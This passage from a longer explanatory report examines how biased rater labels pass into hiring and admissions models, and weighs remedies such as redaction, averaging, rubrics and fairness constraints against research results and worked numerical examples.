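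The gap between the blind version and the control was about a third of a standard deviation, and the effect of blindness was statistically significant only among women, nonbinary people and others who didn't identify as men. The comparison with parity and equal opportunity is even weaker evidence, because people who read those versions were not significantly more likely than the control group to say that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes or equal opportunities. They may not have understood how those versions differed. The blind version also told readers that blindness ensured equal treatment, which is often false when other features act as proxies. The study is therefore better evidence that people like the promise of equal treatment through blindness than that they would approve of what a blind model does.

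### Counterfactual fairness

Changing the name on an application doesn't change the rest of the applicant's history. If women take more career breaks, a score that penalises breaks puts them at a disadvantage but still passes the test, because a woman's break stays on her application when her name is changed to a man's. Kusner and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires a woman's score to be the same as if she had been a man all along, with the education and career she would then have had.

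Let U stand for everything relevant about a person that their group did not cause, and let Sₐ(U) be the score that this person would get as a member of group a. For every applicant with features x in group a, and any other group a′, the standard requires

P(Sₐ(U) = s | X = x, A = a) = P(Sₐ′(U) = s | X = x, A = a).

To check this, an employer needs a causal model, meaning a set of equations for how group and U together produce the features. It then takes three steps:

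1. Estimate U from the applicant's features and group.
2. Change the group in the equations while keeping U the same.
3. Recalculate the features and the score.

Meeting this standard can require using group membership. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers. Suppose a person's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggression. An insurer that ignores race and charges according to X overcharges everyone of that race, but if it knows A, it can subtract A from X and charge according to U.

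Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex had affected every recorded measure, so they had to estimate quantities that race and sex had not affected. One model inferred each student's hidden "knowledge". Another used only the part of each student's test scores and college grades that race and sex did not predict. A model that used all the recorded data had a typical error of 0.873, compared with 0.929 and 0.918 for the two fair models. However, these errors are measured against first-year grades, which the researchers also considered biased.

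The second fair model in effect compares students with the average for their own race and sex, which looks much like demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two standards are basically equivalent. They prove that counterfactually fair scores satisfy parity, and that any score satisfying parity is counterfactually fair under some causal model that can be constructed for it.

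In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper, objects to the second claim, arguing that a causal model has to describe the world and can't be invented to fit the score. Suppose an employer scores applicants by how far they are above or below the average for their own sex. This can satisfy parity. But a woman who is well above the average for women might have been only slightly above the average for men if she had been a man. No data can settle this, because nobody observes the same person as both a man and a woman. Silva does accept that the simplest form of counterfactual fairness implies parity. An employer that adopts that form therefore takes on the difficulties of parity.

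*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a college admissions example in which enforcing various causal definitions of fairness can produce a class that is less academically prepared and less diverse than other natural policies would.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) also raises a philosophical difficulty, which is that someone first has to choose which alternative worlds to consider. A woman who had been born a man might have had different friends, interests and ambitions, and it isn't obvious which of these to hold fixed. Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" and "sex" are shorthand for a large number of more specific things, and that experiments can change one of them, such as the race an employer perceives from a name. An employer can test for this narrower kind of unfairness without a theory of how an applicant's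 life would have gone.

### How much of the penalty gets through

Even the narrower standard is hard to meet when the labels are biased. Isley and colleagues' master's programme experiment shows why most clearly. However, it used admissions data rather than hiring data, and the researchers injected the bias themselves, so it can't show how biased employers' records are or what form their bias takes.

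The researchers treated the real scores of 1,112 applicants as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points. They varied b from 0 to 2.5 and trained models on the altered scores.

For an application x, let μ(x) be the score that a model would predict if it had learned from the true scores. Let π(x) be the probability, judging from the application, that a man sent it. A model trained on the altered scores then predicts

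μ(x) + b × π(x) − b × (1 − π(x)) = μ(x) + b × (2π(x) − 1).

Subtracting the prediction for the female version of an application from the prediction for the male version gives

inherited bias = [μ(male) − μ(female)] + 2b × [π(male) − π(female)].

The first part is the bias that the model would have had even with unbiased labels. With ordinary text embeddings, this was −0.67, meaning the model scored the male version of an application 0.67 points lower than the female version. The second part is the penalty passed on from the raters, and the difference in π was 0.91.

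Isley and colleagues suggest that omitted variables caused this. The embeddings probably missed some qualities that the admissions officers valued and that were more common among the women who applied. The model then used signs that an applicant was a woman as a clue to those qualities. When the researchers gave the model more features, including more detail on academic performance, the difference almost disappeared. This suggests that the officers themselves had not favoured women.

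The two parts have opposite signs, so they can cancel. At b = 0.37, the second part is 2 × 0.37 × 0.91, or about 0.67, which cancels the first. A test that changed only the signals of gender would then show no average bias, even though women's labels were too low. At b = 2.5, the male version would score about 3.9 points higher. If the programme admitted the top 20 percent, it would admit almost no women, and the people it admitted would have lower true scores than those admitted with a fair model.

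### Redaction

The simplest remedy is to remove signals of an applicant's group before the model reads the application. Isley and colleagues used language models to find applicants' names, pronouns, titles, family roles and memberships of organisations such as sororities, and replace them with neutral wording. Changing those signals then can't affect the score, so a model that reads only redacted applications passes the test.

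The remaining text still revealed gender. AUC here is the chance that a model will rank a randomly chosen man's application as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's. It was 99.6 percent with ordinary embeddings and 81.2 percent after redaction, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

This is enough for biased labels to do harm. Suppose a redacted application still has an 80 percent chance of being from a woman, so π(x) = 0.2. The formula then lowers the predicted score by 0.6b for every application with the same features, including those from men. Changing names and pronouns wouldn't reveal the penalty, because the redaction has already removed them.

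Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, found a similar problem in 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. They paired men with women who had the same type of degree and field of study, and similar skills and experience, then removed more and more information.

| Information removed | Model used to predict gender | AUC |
|---|---|---|
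| None | Word frequencies | 85% |
| Names and contact details | Word frequencies | 78% |
| Also gendered words and hobbies | Word frequencies | 75% |
| The same | Neural language model | 82% |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | Neural language model | 72% |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | Neural language model | 54% |

The researchers could lower the AUC to about 70 percent without making a second model worse at predicting callbacks. Further redaction removed information that the screening model needed. The last two rows may also make redaction look more effective than it is, because the researchers did not retrain the gender model after removing those terms, and a retrained model might have used other clues.

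*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) likewise found that race and gender were still quite predictable from redacted job applications. Software that applicants use to write their résumés may add clues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under different names. They could still detect the gender of the name after removing it and neutralising gendered words. Redaction tools can also miss names. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) tested a CV sorter already in use and found that a middle initial had stopped the tool from detecting a name.

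### Removing group information from the features

Orthogonalization goes further by adjusting the numbers that represent each application until they are statistically unrelated to group, whatever clues to group the application contained. If it works, π(x) is the same for every applicant, so a penalty that depends only on gender shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

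However, if the features are unrelated to gender, any shortlist based on them will select men and women at equal rates. Orthogonalization, which is meant to protect individuals, therefore imposes demographic parity. If the women who applied were better qualified, the adjustment would remove part of their real advantage. Isley and colleagues reject orthogonalization for this reason, though they did not test it.

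The method may also remove very little in practice. When Parasurama and Sedoc tried word embeddings from which earlier researchers had removed a "gender direction", the AUC for predicting gender fell only from 68 to 67 percent.

### Averaging over male and female versions

An employer can instead leave the model alone and change how it uses the results. Marginalization scores a male version and a female version of each application, then combines them:

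final score = w × S(male version) + (1 − w) × S(female version),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Both versions of an application get the same final score, so this method also passes the test automatically.

The weakness of averaging is that it removes every difference between the two versions' scores, whatever the cause. In the admissions data with no added bias, the model scored the female version 0.67 points higher. With w = ½, averaging would take about a third of a point off the typical woman's score and add the same to the typical man's. But the model's preference for female versions made up for good qualities that the embeddings had missed, so removing it without adding those qualities made the model underrate women. Marginalized models admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class than the models Isley and colleagues recommend.

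### Scoring only job-relevant criteria

Isley and colleagues recommend choosing what to include instead of trying to remove what is harmful. They worked with the programme's admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 measures:

- 335 of academic performance, such as grades in particular courses.
- 39 of recommendation letters, such as how strongly the writer endorsed the applicant.
- 14 of essay quality, such as clarity.
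- 8 of work history, such as seniority.

Language models scored each application on these measures, and a separate statistical model learned from the biased labels how much weight to give each measure. The labels were still just as biased, but the statistical model now had far fewer ways to infer which applicants were women.

At every level of b, changing the signals of gender had almost no effect on the rubric model's scores. The rubric model also admitted a more gender-balanced class, with higher true scores, than models that used ordinary embeddings, redacted embeddings, marginalization, or ordinary embeddings and the rubric together.

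The experiment gave the rubric some advantages. Staff from the programme whose scores served as the truth helped to write it, so it probably covered most of what those scores reflected. The added penalty depended only on gender and chance, whereas a real rater might penalise women for particular things, such as a career break. An employer whose managers disagree about what makes a good employee would find it harder to write such a rubric. Even for the master's programme, the researchers had to observe evaluations and take part in committee discussions to write one.

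### Why more information can make predictions worse

The model predicted the true scores better with the rubric alone than with the rubric and the embeddings together, although adding the embeddings helped it predict the biased scores.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain when this happens. Suppose a model already uses features X and an employer considers adding Z. Both versions of the model learn from the recorded label, Y'. Their theorem amounts to

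change in average squared error against Y = V − 2C.

V measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for people with the same X. C is the average covariance between the new predictions and the unbiased label among those people, which is positive if those with higher unbiased labels tend to get higher predictions. Adding Z helps only if 2C is greater than V. If Z is unrelated to the unbiased label once X is known, C is zero, and any use of Z does harm.

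Gender is a simple example. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and men and women with the same qualifications are equally suitable. Raters add b points to men's scores and subtract b points from women's. A model that uses gender will then predict scores b points too high for men and b points too low for women, which adds b² to the average squared error. A model without gender, or clues to it, does not make this error.

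A feature can also predict a higher value of one label and a lower value of the other. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of them. Something similar could happen if a company used past ratings to choose whom to promote. Of two employees with equal ratings, the one with the more lenient manager is probably weaker, but is likely to get the higher rating next year if the managers stay the same. Including the manager's identity in the model would therefore improve its predictions of ratings but worsen its predictions of ability.

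The researchers also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of health-care programmes. Both models predicted patients' costs, the biased label. One used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Removing features thus reduced the harm from the biased label without replacing it.

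It is hard to know which features to remove, because an employer can calculate how a feature relates to the recorded label but not how it relates to the unbiased one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting accurate labels for a small sample, or checking whether the choice holds up under a range of plausible assumptions. They also show that extra features generally help if the errors in the labels are just independent noise. An employer who uses a rubric makes the choice by judgement, on the theory that features irrelevant to the job are more likely to carry the raters' bias than useful information.

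### Bias in the weights

Isley and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels can distort the weights a model gives even to legitimate criteria. If women do more public service and raters mark women down, a model may learn to give public service too little weight.

Suppose that women make up 80 percent of applicants with public service experience and 40 percent of those without it. Raters again add b to men's scores and subtract b from women's. This lowers the average score of people with public service by 0.6b and raises the average for everyone else by 0.2b. The model's weight on public service is therefore 0.8b too low. If b is 1 and public service is really worth one point, the model gives it only 0.2 points.

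Every applicant with public service then loses out, male or female, but more of them are women. Changing names and pronouns in a test doesn't reveal this harm, because the model treats the male and female versions of each application identically. The rubric protects strongly against disparate treatment under US law, but less against this indirect harm. In the admissions experiment, the share of women admitted stayed stable even when b was large, so the weights can't have shifted much against women. If an employer uses only a few criteria, some closely linked to gender, the share of women it hires might fall.

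## Whether a fairness constraint can undo biased labels

An employer that has only biased labels can still impose a fairness standard while training its model. The employer then picks the rule that best fits the labels among those that meet the standard. This usually reduces accuracy when the labels are correct, but when they are biased, the constraint might keep the model from learning the raters' mistakes and lead it to the decisions that unbiased labels would have produced.

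Blum and Stangl proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) that a fairness constraint can undo biased labels. Their proof relies on strong assumptions, so the case for using a constraint this way depends on how closely real hiring records match those assumptions.

### A case where the repair works

Call an applicant promising if the best possible rule, given the features, would shortlist them. In hiring terms, Blum and Stangl assume that:

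- The same share of men and women, p, is promising.
- The best rule is wrong about a share η of applicants, and its errors fall evenly. So 1 − η of promising applicants are suitable, and so are η of the others.
- Raters judge men correctly but mark down a share ν of suitable women, chosen at random.

The first two assumptions make the true base rates equal. The best rule may differ between men and women, so the model has to know or infer applicants' sex. If one rule suited both groups, the employer could simply learn it from the men's records, which are unbiased.

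Suppose that 700 men and 300 women apply, half of each group is promising, η is 0.2 and ν is 0.4.

| | Applicants | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising men | 350 | 280 | 280 |
| Other men | 350 | 70 | 70 |
| Promising women | 150 | 120 | 72 |
| Other women | 150 | 30 | 18 |

Because 80 percent of promising women are suitable and the raters passed 60 percent of suitable women, only 48 percent of promising women (0.8 × 0.6) have a good label. A model that shortlists the promising women differs from the labels of 96 women (78 promising women with bad labels and 18 others with good ones). A model that rejects every woman differs from the labels of only 90. Training without a constraint therefore produces the model that rejects every woman, including the suitable women the raters passed.

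Equal opportunity prevents a model from rejecting every woman while shortlisting suitable men, because it requires the model to shortlist the same share of the applicants recorded as suitable in each group. A model that rejects every woman would have to reject every man too. The best rule under this constraint shortlists the promising applicants in both groups. Compared with that rule, rejecting everyone would remove 6 disagreements with the women's records but add 210 with the men's.

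The best rule also has to pass the equal opportunity test on the biased records, and it does. Because the raters marked women down at random, the 90 women still recorded as suitable are a random sample of the 150 who really are. The best rule finds 72 of the 90, or 80 percent, which is the same share as 120 of 150. In symbols, the share of good labels that survive, 1 − ν, cancels out:

p(1 − η)(1 − ν) / [p(1 − η)(1 − ν) + (1 − p)η(1 − ν)] = p(1 − η) / [p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η].

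The right-hand side is also the true positive rate for men, so the records show equal opportunity exactly when it holds in reality.

### The exact conditions

The full theorem allows for missing records as well as wrong labels. Let r be women's share of applicants, and let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of suitable and unsuitable women whose records survive. Training under equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

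(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first condition means that the best rule disagrees with fewer records than rejecting everyone would, and the second means that it disagrees with fewer than accepting everyone would. Blum and Stangl show that the best rule needs to be compared only with these two extremes. They take any other rule that satisfies equal opportunity and adjust it, without making it fit the records worse, until it is a mixture of the best rule and one of the extremes. The number of disagreements changes linearly as the mixture shifts from one rule to the other, so it is lowest at one of the two rules.

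If no records are missing, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to

rν < (1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)).

Without a constraint, ν itself has to be below this limit, which is 0.375 in the example. The raters' error rate of 0.4 exceeds the limit, but rν is only 0.12. The constraint in effect multiplies the raters' error rate by women's share of the applicants, because the men's accurate records counteract the errors.

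The repair therefore works best when the marked-down group is small and the features are informative. If women were half of the applicants, it would work until raters marked down 75 percent of suitable women. If the best rule were also wrong about 40 percent of applicants, the repair would fail once raters marked down a third of suitable women. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so an employer with a few hundred records can't count on the repair working up to these limits.

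### Why some constraints work and others don't

A constraint can recover the best rule only if that rule appears to satisfy it on the biased records. This is how the correct shortlist of 350 men and 150 women looks in the example:

| Measured on the records | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| People recorded as suitable who reach the shortlist | 80% | 80% |
| People recorded as unsuitable who reach the shortlist | 20% | 37% |
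| People on the shortlist who are recorded as suitable | 80% | 48% |

Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, but it rules out the correct shortlist. Of the 210 women recorded as unsuitable, 60 are suitable, and the best rule rightly shortlists most of those 60. Each one it shortlists counts as a false positive when checked against the records.

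Calibration rules out the correct shortlist too, because the women on it have fewer good labels than the men. In the version of their paper published a year later, Blum and Stangl (2020) add that when records of suitable women are missing, requiring calibration can be worse than imposing no constraint.

When the labels are wrong but the records are complete, demographic parity seems to work as well as equal opportunity in this model. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derive the conditions under which parity recovers the best rule, and with no missing records these reduce to the same limit on rν. Blum and Stangl conclude that parity fails, but their counterexample involves missing records. If half of the suitable women are missing from the files, a perfect rule that selects half of all women selects only a third of those who remain.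 Wrong labels don't have this effect because they don't remove anyone from the files.

Re-weighting is a simpler alternative to a constraint. Blum and Stangl's version, which is cruder than Jiang and Nachum's, counts each good label for a woman Z times, with Z chosen to give women the same ratio of good to bad labels as men. In the example, Z is 210/90, or about 2.33. The promising women's 72 good labels then count as 168, more than their 78 bad ones, while the other women's good labels count as 42, fewer than their 132 bad ones. The model therefore shortlists the promising women and not the others.

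However, the re-weighted records imply that 68 percent of promising women are suitable, when the true figure is 80 percent. Re-weighting corrects the decisions in this example but only partly corrects the probabilities behind them. That may help explain why Favier and colleagues, re-examining earlier experiments, found that a form of re-weighting dealt with skewed samples but not with label bias.

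Missing records can also hide the raters' errors from this method. Suppose that 60 of 240 women are suitable and the features identify them perfectly, but raters give 30 of them bad labels and two-thirds of the unsuitable women are missing from the files. That leaves 30 good labels among 120 women, or 25 percent, which is the correct base rate. If the men's rate is also 25 percent, re-weighting changes nothing, and shortlisting the 60 suitable women fits the labels no better than rejecting them. Equal opportunity still recovers the right rule in this case.

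### Borderline applicants

In Blum and Stangl's model, every applicant has either an 80 percent or a 20 percent chance of being suitable when η is 0.2. Sharma and Deshpande's proof shows why the gap between these two values matters. Randomly marking women down lowers their chances of a good label but doesn't change how they rank relative to one another. A model trained under equal opportunity therefore sets a cut-off for each group on the true chance of being suitable. Biased labels move the cut-offs, but if both stay inside the gap, nobody's decision changes.

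Their proof also allows the best rule to be more accurate for some applicants than for others, as long as the gap remains and the base rates are equal. Real applicants are unlikely to leave such a gap. Suppose that half of the applicants are women and that everyone's chance of being suitable is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unbiased labels, the employer would shortlist everyone above 0.5. If raters mark down 40 percent of suitable women, the results are:

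| Training | Men's cut-off | Women's cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Biased labels, no constraint | 0.50 | 0.83 | 50% | 17% |
| Biased labels, parity or equal opportunity | 0.625 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The constraint treats men and women equally as groups, but it doesn't recover the right decisions. One in eight applicants of each sex loses a place that unbiased labels would have given them. The common cut-off is 1/(2(1 − rν)), so it rises with the raters' errors and with women's share of the applicants.

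In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh prove, without assuming equal base rates, that this pattern holds generally when applicants with higher scores are more likely to be suitable. If raters mark down suitable members of the disadvantaged group at random, a model trained under demographic parity or equal opportunity still meets that standard on unbiased labels. But the cut-offs rise for both groups, and the employer does worse than with unbiased labels. A model trained to equalise false positive rates does not equalise them on unbiased labels.

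Researchers tested fairness constraints on US credit scores. They treated the recorded repayment rates as correct, then lowered the rates for Black borrowers by up to half to simulate biased labels. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender with no constraint would have rejected every Black applicant. All the constraints prevented that. The cut-offs rose less under equal opportunity than under demographic parity, so the lender lost less money under equal opportunity.

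A benefit of the higher cut-off for men is that it gives an employer with few female applicants more reason to correct errors in women's labels. Without a constraint, those errors don't affect men, but with one they make the employer lose good male applicants as well.

An employer with a fixed number of places may avoid the problem altogether. In the example of evenly spread applicants, an employer that must shortlist half of all applicants under demographic parity takes the top half of the men and the top half of the women. Random marking down doesn't change the order of the women, so these are the same people it would have chosen with unbiased labels. Employers often have a fixed number of places, so a fairness constraint is more likely to undo the bias in hiring than in lending, where the lender can approve as many or as few people as it likes.

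Sharma and Deshpande offer two other ways to deal with borderline cases, one of which is to let the model abstain. If an abstaining model trained on unbiased labels would satisfy equal opportunity among the people it does judge, the constraint can recover that model's decisions about them under the same conditions as before. An employer could send the rest to a human reviewer, although that reviewer might share the raters' prejudice.

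The other approach is to assume that the best rule is robust, meaning that it stays the best when everyone's chance of being suitable changes by a small amount, ε. This assumption works for any distribution of applicants and any type of model, but it tolerates much less bias. With complete records and equal base rates, the main condition becomes rν ≤ ε. If ε is 0.05 and half of the applicants are women (r = 0.5), the guarantee holds if raters mark down at most a tenth of suitable women (ν ≤ 0.1).

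Sharma and Deshpande also consider bias that enters in several stages. For example, a screener, an interviewer and a manager might each mark down 40 percent of the suitable women who still have a good label, leaving only 22 percent of suitable women with one. In the original model with η = 0.2 and equal numbers of men and women, equal opportunity would undo the bias from one or two such stages but not from three.

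### Raters who favour men

Raters may also mark up unsuitable men. Liao and Naghizadeh find that demographic parity also holds under this error, but equal opportunity generally doesn't. If raters only mark down suitable women, every woman labelled suitable still is, whereas marking up unsuitable men adds them to the group labelled suitable. The share of that group on the shortlist then no longer measures the share of suitable men the model selects.

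An employer who suspects both kinds of error has a reason to prefer parity to equal opportunity. Neither standard is generally safe if the features themselves are wrong, for example if a test gives women lower scores than their ability warrants.

### Measuring accuracy against the right labels

Even if a constraint brings a model closer to the truth, the employer's tests may show it becoming less accurate, because they compare the model with the biased labels. In the first example, the correct shortlist matches the biased labels for 764 of the 1,000 records, while a model that rejects every woman matches them for 770. Measured against the truth, the correct shortlist is right for 800 applicants and the other model for 710.

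Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) showed this experimentally in *Unlocking Fairness*. They generated data with known labels, added bias against one group, and trained several models on the biased version. They did the same with the COMPAS data, treating the recorded outcomes as correct and sampling them to equalize base rates. Models with more equal selection rates were often less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the original labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of added bias.

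Wick and colleagues assumed that the groups were equal, and a critic could say that this built the answer into the data. They reply that equal groups make the improvement possible but don't guarantee it, because a model that guesses at random also selects the groups at equal rates. They also ran the COMPAS test without equalising the base rates. Enforcing parity then reduced accuracy when little label bias was added, because the base rates differed, and improved it only once the added bias was large enough.

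Some evidence comes from labels that were already biased, rather than biased by researchers for a test. *ABCFair* (2024) compared fairness methods on a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels for the same people. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate when measured against those labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy did worse on the unbiased labels. An employer that picks the constraint with the smallest apparent loss of accuracy may therefore pick the one that corrects the least bias.

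Wick and colleagues also tested unrepresentative records by removing suitable members of one group from the training data. Models that enforced parity on those data overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group, but a model that enforced it on a large set of unlabelled cases kept the selection ratio close to 1. Employers could use this second approach by measuring selection rates on everyone who applied, since they usually have far more applications than ratings.

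### When the true base rates differ

When base rates differ, the best rule may no longer satisfy the constraint. Suppose there are still 700 men and 300 women, but only 90 of the women are promising. With η still at 0.2, 114 women are suitable. The best rule selects 72 of them, or 63 percent, compared with 80 percent of suitable men. The raters again mark down 40 percent of suitable women.

Training under equal opportunity now has to close a real gap. The best fit to the records is to shortlist the 90 promising women and turn away about 74 promising men, 59 of whom are suitable. Demographic parity would instead add 60 unpromising women, 12 of whom are suitable. Both constraints correct the raters' errors about promising women, whom unconstrained training would have rejected, but introduce new errors.

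Equal opportunity depends less on equal base rates as the features improve, while demographic parity depends on them no matter how good the features are. This is a good argument for equal opportunity when an employer has detailed information about applicants but doubts the "we're all equal" assumption.

### When the penalty falls unevenly

The more serious problem for hiring is the assumption that raters mark women down at random. Suppose that half of the 150 promising women in the first example have taken a career break and, for simplicity, that none of the unpromising women has. Raters mark down 90 percent of the suitable women with breaks and judge all the other women correctly.

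| | Applicants | Truly suitable | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising women, no break | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Promising women, career break | 75 | 60 | 6 |
| Other women | 150 | 30 | 30 |

The raters now make 54 mistakes instead of 60, but neither constraint corrects them. Demographic parity makes the model shortlist 150 women. It picks the 75 promising women without breaks, then 75 unpromising women, because 20 percent of unpromising women have good labels compared with 8 percent of the women with breaks. Only 15 of those 75 unpromising women are suitable, and the model passes over 60 suitable women with breaks.

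Equal opportunity does no better. The model shortlists only the 75 promising women without breaks, who include 60 of the 96 women recorded as suitable, or 62.5 percent. It then rejects about 77 promising men so that it also shortlists 62.5 percent of the men recorded as suitable. Of the women who are actually suitable, it shortlists 40 percent. With no constraint, the model would have shortlisted the same 75 women and kept the men it rejected.

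A group constraint can make a model select more women or fewer men, but which women it selects still depends on the labels. If the raters' penalty changed how the women rank against each other, the constraint can't restore the original order. Raters who object to career breaks, part-time work or women's colleges would cause this error, and they seem at least as likely as raters who penalise every woman equally.

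Fogliato and colleagues show how to predict the direction of the error. Applied to hiring, their result implies that the records overstate the share of suitable women a model finds if the model is better at finding those whom raters recognised than those whom they missed. This is likely for a model trained on the same raters' judgements.

The COMPAS and Pennsylvania results described earlier show how a few undetected reoffenders could overturn a finding about calibration. If undetected reoffenders made up about 7 percent of White defendants, COMPAS would have failed a regression test of calibration, regardless of which defendants they were.

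The same uncertainty affects measures of accuracy. COMPAS ranked a random White reoffender above a random White non-reoffender 69 percent of the time. If 5 percent of White defendants were undetected reoffenders, the true figure could be anywhere from 63 to 76 percent, and if 12 percent were, it could be from 51 to 84 percent. Assuming that the errors were random within each group would narrow these ranges, but the recorded data generally can't show whether that assumption is true.

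Researchers have recently tried to learn the pattern of label errors instead of assuming it. *GFLC* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Tjandra and Wiens that allows errors to depend on a person's features. The method learns the pattern from an "alignment set", a small group of cases with both the recorded label and the correct one. An employer could build this set by reassessing a random sample, as suggested earlier for checking corrected labels. In the career-break example, a sample of 60 women would include about 15 promising women with breaks. One of these 15 would be recorded as suitable, while accurate raters would judge about 12 of them suitable.

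## What synthetic hiring benchmarks show

Reassessing applicants takes time, and the new raters may share the old raters' prejudice. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing the applicants. They write the rule that determines each applicant's merit, so they know the unbiased label exactly. They then add a penalty to the labels and check whether a model trained on them still finds the best applicants. Isley and colleagues also added a penalty, but they applied it to real admissions scores, whereas the researchers in the studies below invented the merit too.

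### How FairCVdb works

FairCVdb is a public dataset of 24,000 invented applicants. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in Multimodal AI*, introduced it along with FairCVtest, a set of experiments that use it. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning*, added text. In the 2023 version, each profile contains:

- Seven competencies: education, availability, previous experience, whether there is a recommendation letter, and ability in three languages.
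- A name, an occupation and a short biography, which come from a real person's online biography and match the profile's gender.
- A photograph of a real face that matches the profile's gender and ethnicity.

The applicant's merit, or blind score, is a weighted sum:

blind score = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₇x₇ + α₈q + β.

Here x₁ to x₇ are the competencies, q is how well the applicant's professional sector suits the job, and β is a little random noise. The researchers set the weights (the α's) by hand after consulting a recruitment expert. Gender doesn't appear in the formula, so men and women have nearly the same spread of blind scores. To imitate prejudiced raters, the researchers made a second set of scores that penalised women and a third that penalised one ethnic group and favoured another.

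Researchers trained a neural network on 19,200 profiles under three conditions, then used it to rank the other 4,800. They also tested how accurately a separate classifier could guess gender from the network's internal features.

| Condition | Scores used in training | Biographies and photographs | Women in the top 1,000 | Accuracy of guessing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Blind | Original | 48.1% | 65.0% |
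| Biased | Biased | Original | 27.1% | 89.5% |
| Agnostic | Biased | Gender signals removed | 47.2% | 54.1% |

The network was not given gender as a separate feature, but inferring it from the text and photographs helped the network predict the biased scores it was trained on. The selection ratio fell from 0.93 in the neutral condition to 0.37 in the biased one. Removing the gender signals raised it to 0.89, even though the training scores were just as biased.

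In the 2020 experiments, the model's ranking was biased against women only when its inputs contained information about gender. When Peña and colleagues trained a model on biased scores using only the competencies, women made up half of the top 100. Adding gender as a feature cut their share to 13 percent. Using a photograph instead of the gender column raised it to 23 percent, and removing gender information from the photograph's features brought it back to 50 percent. The competencies contained no clue to gender, so the model could only spread the penalty over everyone, which left the ranking unchanged, as in the earlier example of raters who took 0.1 off every woman's mark.

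The repair was less complete for ethnicity. The favoured group's share of the top 1,000 fell from 50.8 percent in the biased condition to 36.7 percent in the agnostic condition, while the penalised group's share rose from 18.8 to 30.6 percent. A classifier could still correctly guess an applicant's ethnic group, out of three, 48.9 percent of the time. Peña and colleagues attribute this to clues in the competencies, which they had not changed.

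### Language models that read the biographies

In a later study, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, left out the photographs and used language models to read the biographies. They shortlisted the top 500 of the 4,800 test profiles and counted how many of the people with the highest blind scores the shortlist included. These are the results with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018:

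| Training | Selection ratio | Best men found | Best women found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scores | 0.946 | 76.8% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Biased scores | 0.441 | 87.6% | 54.8% | 71.2% |
| Biased scores, gendered words removed | 0.969 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 75.4% |
| Biased scores, adversarial training | 0.845 | 86.4% | 79.6% | 83.0% |

Training on biased scores hurt the employer as well as the women. The percentages are consistent with a true top 500 of 250 men and 250 women. If that was the split, the biased model shortlisted 347 men, of whom 219 were in the true top 500, and 153 women, of whom 137 were. About 90 percent of the shortlisted women were among the best applicants, compared with 63 percent of the men.

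The researchers found the gendered words by measuring how much each word in a biography affected the biased model's score. They listed the most influential words for men and women in each sector. The women's lists included "husband", "children" and "family". In education, "psychology" and "health" appeared on the women's list, and "technology", "engineering" and "economics" on the men's. The researchers replaced such words and all names with a blank marker, then retrained the model on the same biased scores.

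This worked well partly because a biography in FairCVdb affects the blind score only through the applicant's sector. Removing "engineering" therefore makes little difference as long as the model can still recognise the sector. But a real employer might need to know that an applicant had studied engineering. Parasurama and Sedoc found this problem with real résumés, where heavy redaction removed information that the screening model needed.

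Adversarial training leaves the text unchanged. A second network predicts gender from the main network's internal features, and the main network learns to predict the scores while making those gender predictions fail. This raised recall to 83.0 percent, almost five points higher than training on the blind scores. With RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, recall was 80.0 percent with adversarial training and 75.2 percent with training on the blind scores.

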